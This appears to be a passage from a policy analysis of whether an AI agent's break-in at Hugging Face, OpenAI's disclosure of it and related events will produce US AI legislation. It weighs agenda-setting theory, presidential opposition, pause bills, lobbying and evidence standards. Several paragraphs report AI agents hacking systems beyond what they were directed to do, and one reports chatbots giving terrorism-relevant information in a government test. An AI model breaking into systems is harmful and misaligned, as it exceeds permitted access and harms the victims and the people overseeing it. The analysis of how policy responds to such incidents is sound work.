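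The evidence linking Mythos Preview to the June order is stronger but still circumstantial. Trump signed the order 56 days after Anthropic announced the model, and the order's provisions on hacking tests and software flaws would be sensible responses to such a model. But governments had been testing models' cyber skills for years, and other developers were making similar progress.

It is hard to tell what led to the accord because so much happened just before it. In the four weeks before the signing, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training again. An election was also approaching. The accord's wording on unintended hacking suggests that break-ins by AI agents influenced what the companies promised, but they might have signed an accord even without the break-ins.

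Only the inquiries have a clear cause. In his letter, Hawley names the Hugging Face incident and relies on METR's report. The break-in therefore put AI agents on the congressional agenda, as Birkland's theory predicts. Whether a problem on the agenda leads to a law depends on the other two streams.

### Why politics has held back a law

Trump has repeatedly opposed slowing AI down. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" it, according to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an AP report carried by WPXI, says he sees the industry as vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries, and prefers companies to police themselves.

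The political stream may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

The new Congress meets on 3 January, more than five months after OpenAI's disclosure. If Downs is right, interest in the break-in may have faded by then, but the election could open a new policy window even without that interest.

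Trump can still veto a bill. If every member votes, Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, so supporters would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans favour limits, but lawmakers haven't agreed on which rules to include or whether a federal law should replace the states' laws. The companies and their critics can both support "federal rules" while taking opposite positions on replacing state laws.

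### Is a warning shot enough?

A warning shot is an event that reveals a serious danger without causing the full harm. Mengesha observes that many researchers expect governments to accept expensive measures only after harmful incidents or near misses. An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, writing in a personal capacity, called it a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

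Sceptics think even a near miss will change little, because Congress has a poor record on technology. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards over three years, but Congress did little about it. Mother Jones notes that most AI bills have never reached a committee vote, and describes Hawley's investigation as a "mild concession" to public opposition.

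The EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws before any AI model had caused a catastrophe, so this view is too pessimistic as a general rule. Most of those laws focus on reporting and on plans that the companies write themselves, so warnings may be enough to bring about modest duties but not a power to stop a model. The June export order, which followed a bypass with no known victims, is an exception.

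A positive result can also reach the political agenda because a politician requested the test. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, each produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI objected that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT, but Hassan still planned hearings for the new Congress.

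Others argue that a warning is enough if plans are ready. Mengesha wants institutions to build the capacity to respond before a focusing event, because AI harms may be too severe or too fast for people to learn from experience. The export order partly supports this. Officials could act quickly because they already had a law to use, though it was poorly suited to the danger.

The Frontier Act existed before the break-in and included incident reports, outside audits and an emergency power to suspend a model. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but it was still not law. A ready draft saves time when a policy window opens, but the bill still needs votes and can still be vetoed.

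### The danger of bad rules

A policy window can also allow a badly designed rule to pass. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill to ban superintelligence would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. The EU uses the same figure to decide which developers must notify the Commission. A rough threshold does little damage when it only requires notification, but using one to stop development does much more.

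During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covered. Read literally, this could prevent a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw. Legislators could add an exception with careful drafting, but they are less likely to notice such problems if they rush a bill through while public anger is high. If they draft slowly, however, they could lose the chance to pass the bill.

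Companies may also use the window to obtain rules that suit them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October, while OpenAI was calling for federal safety requirements. OpenAI says the donation was personal, and Brockman has written that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation.

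The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI's proposals are insincere. Altman complains that critics accuse companies of trying to capture regulators when they call for caution and of endangering everyone when they don't. Both accusations are easy to make without reading the proposals. A better test is whether a proposal would make its corporate supporters give anything up and whether it would let outsiders check their compliance. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would be a bad result even if it were mandatory.

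### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

Demanding strong evidence first helps prevent hasty rules, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawmakers who wait for proof before requiring openness may never get the information they need. Companies control much of the evidence and publish it selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and a danger without precedent leaves no record until it happens.

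Casper and colleagues compare recent arguments about AI with earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from delay, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself, because people can also cite uncertainty honestly and some past alarms turned out to be wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One group of researchers that Casper and colleagues criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose risks. California has taken roughly this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, saying that policy should rest on empirical evidence, and signed SB 53, the state's reporting law, a year later.

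The Hugging Face incident supports the case for such rules. Two months after the attack, senators still did not know exactly who at OpenAI had known what, and the independent reviewers had not been allowed to investigate it. METR has since proposed that independent researchers examine the root causes of serious AI misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs encouraged it and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Congress could require these investigations without first deciding how dangerous the models are or whether to slow their development.
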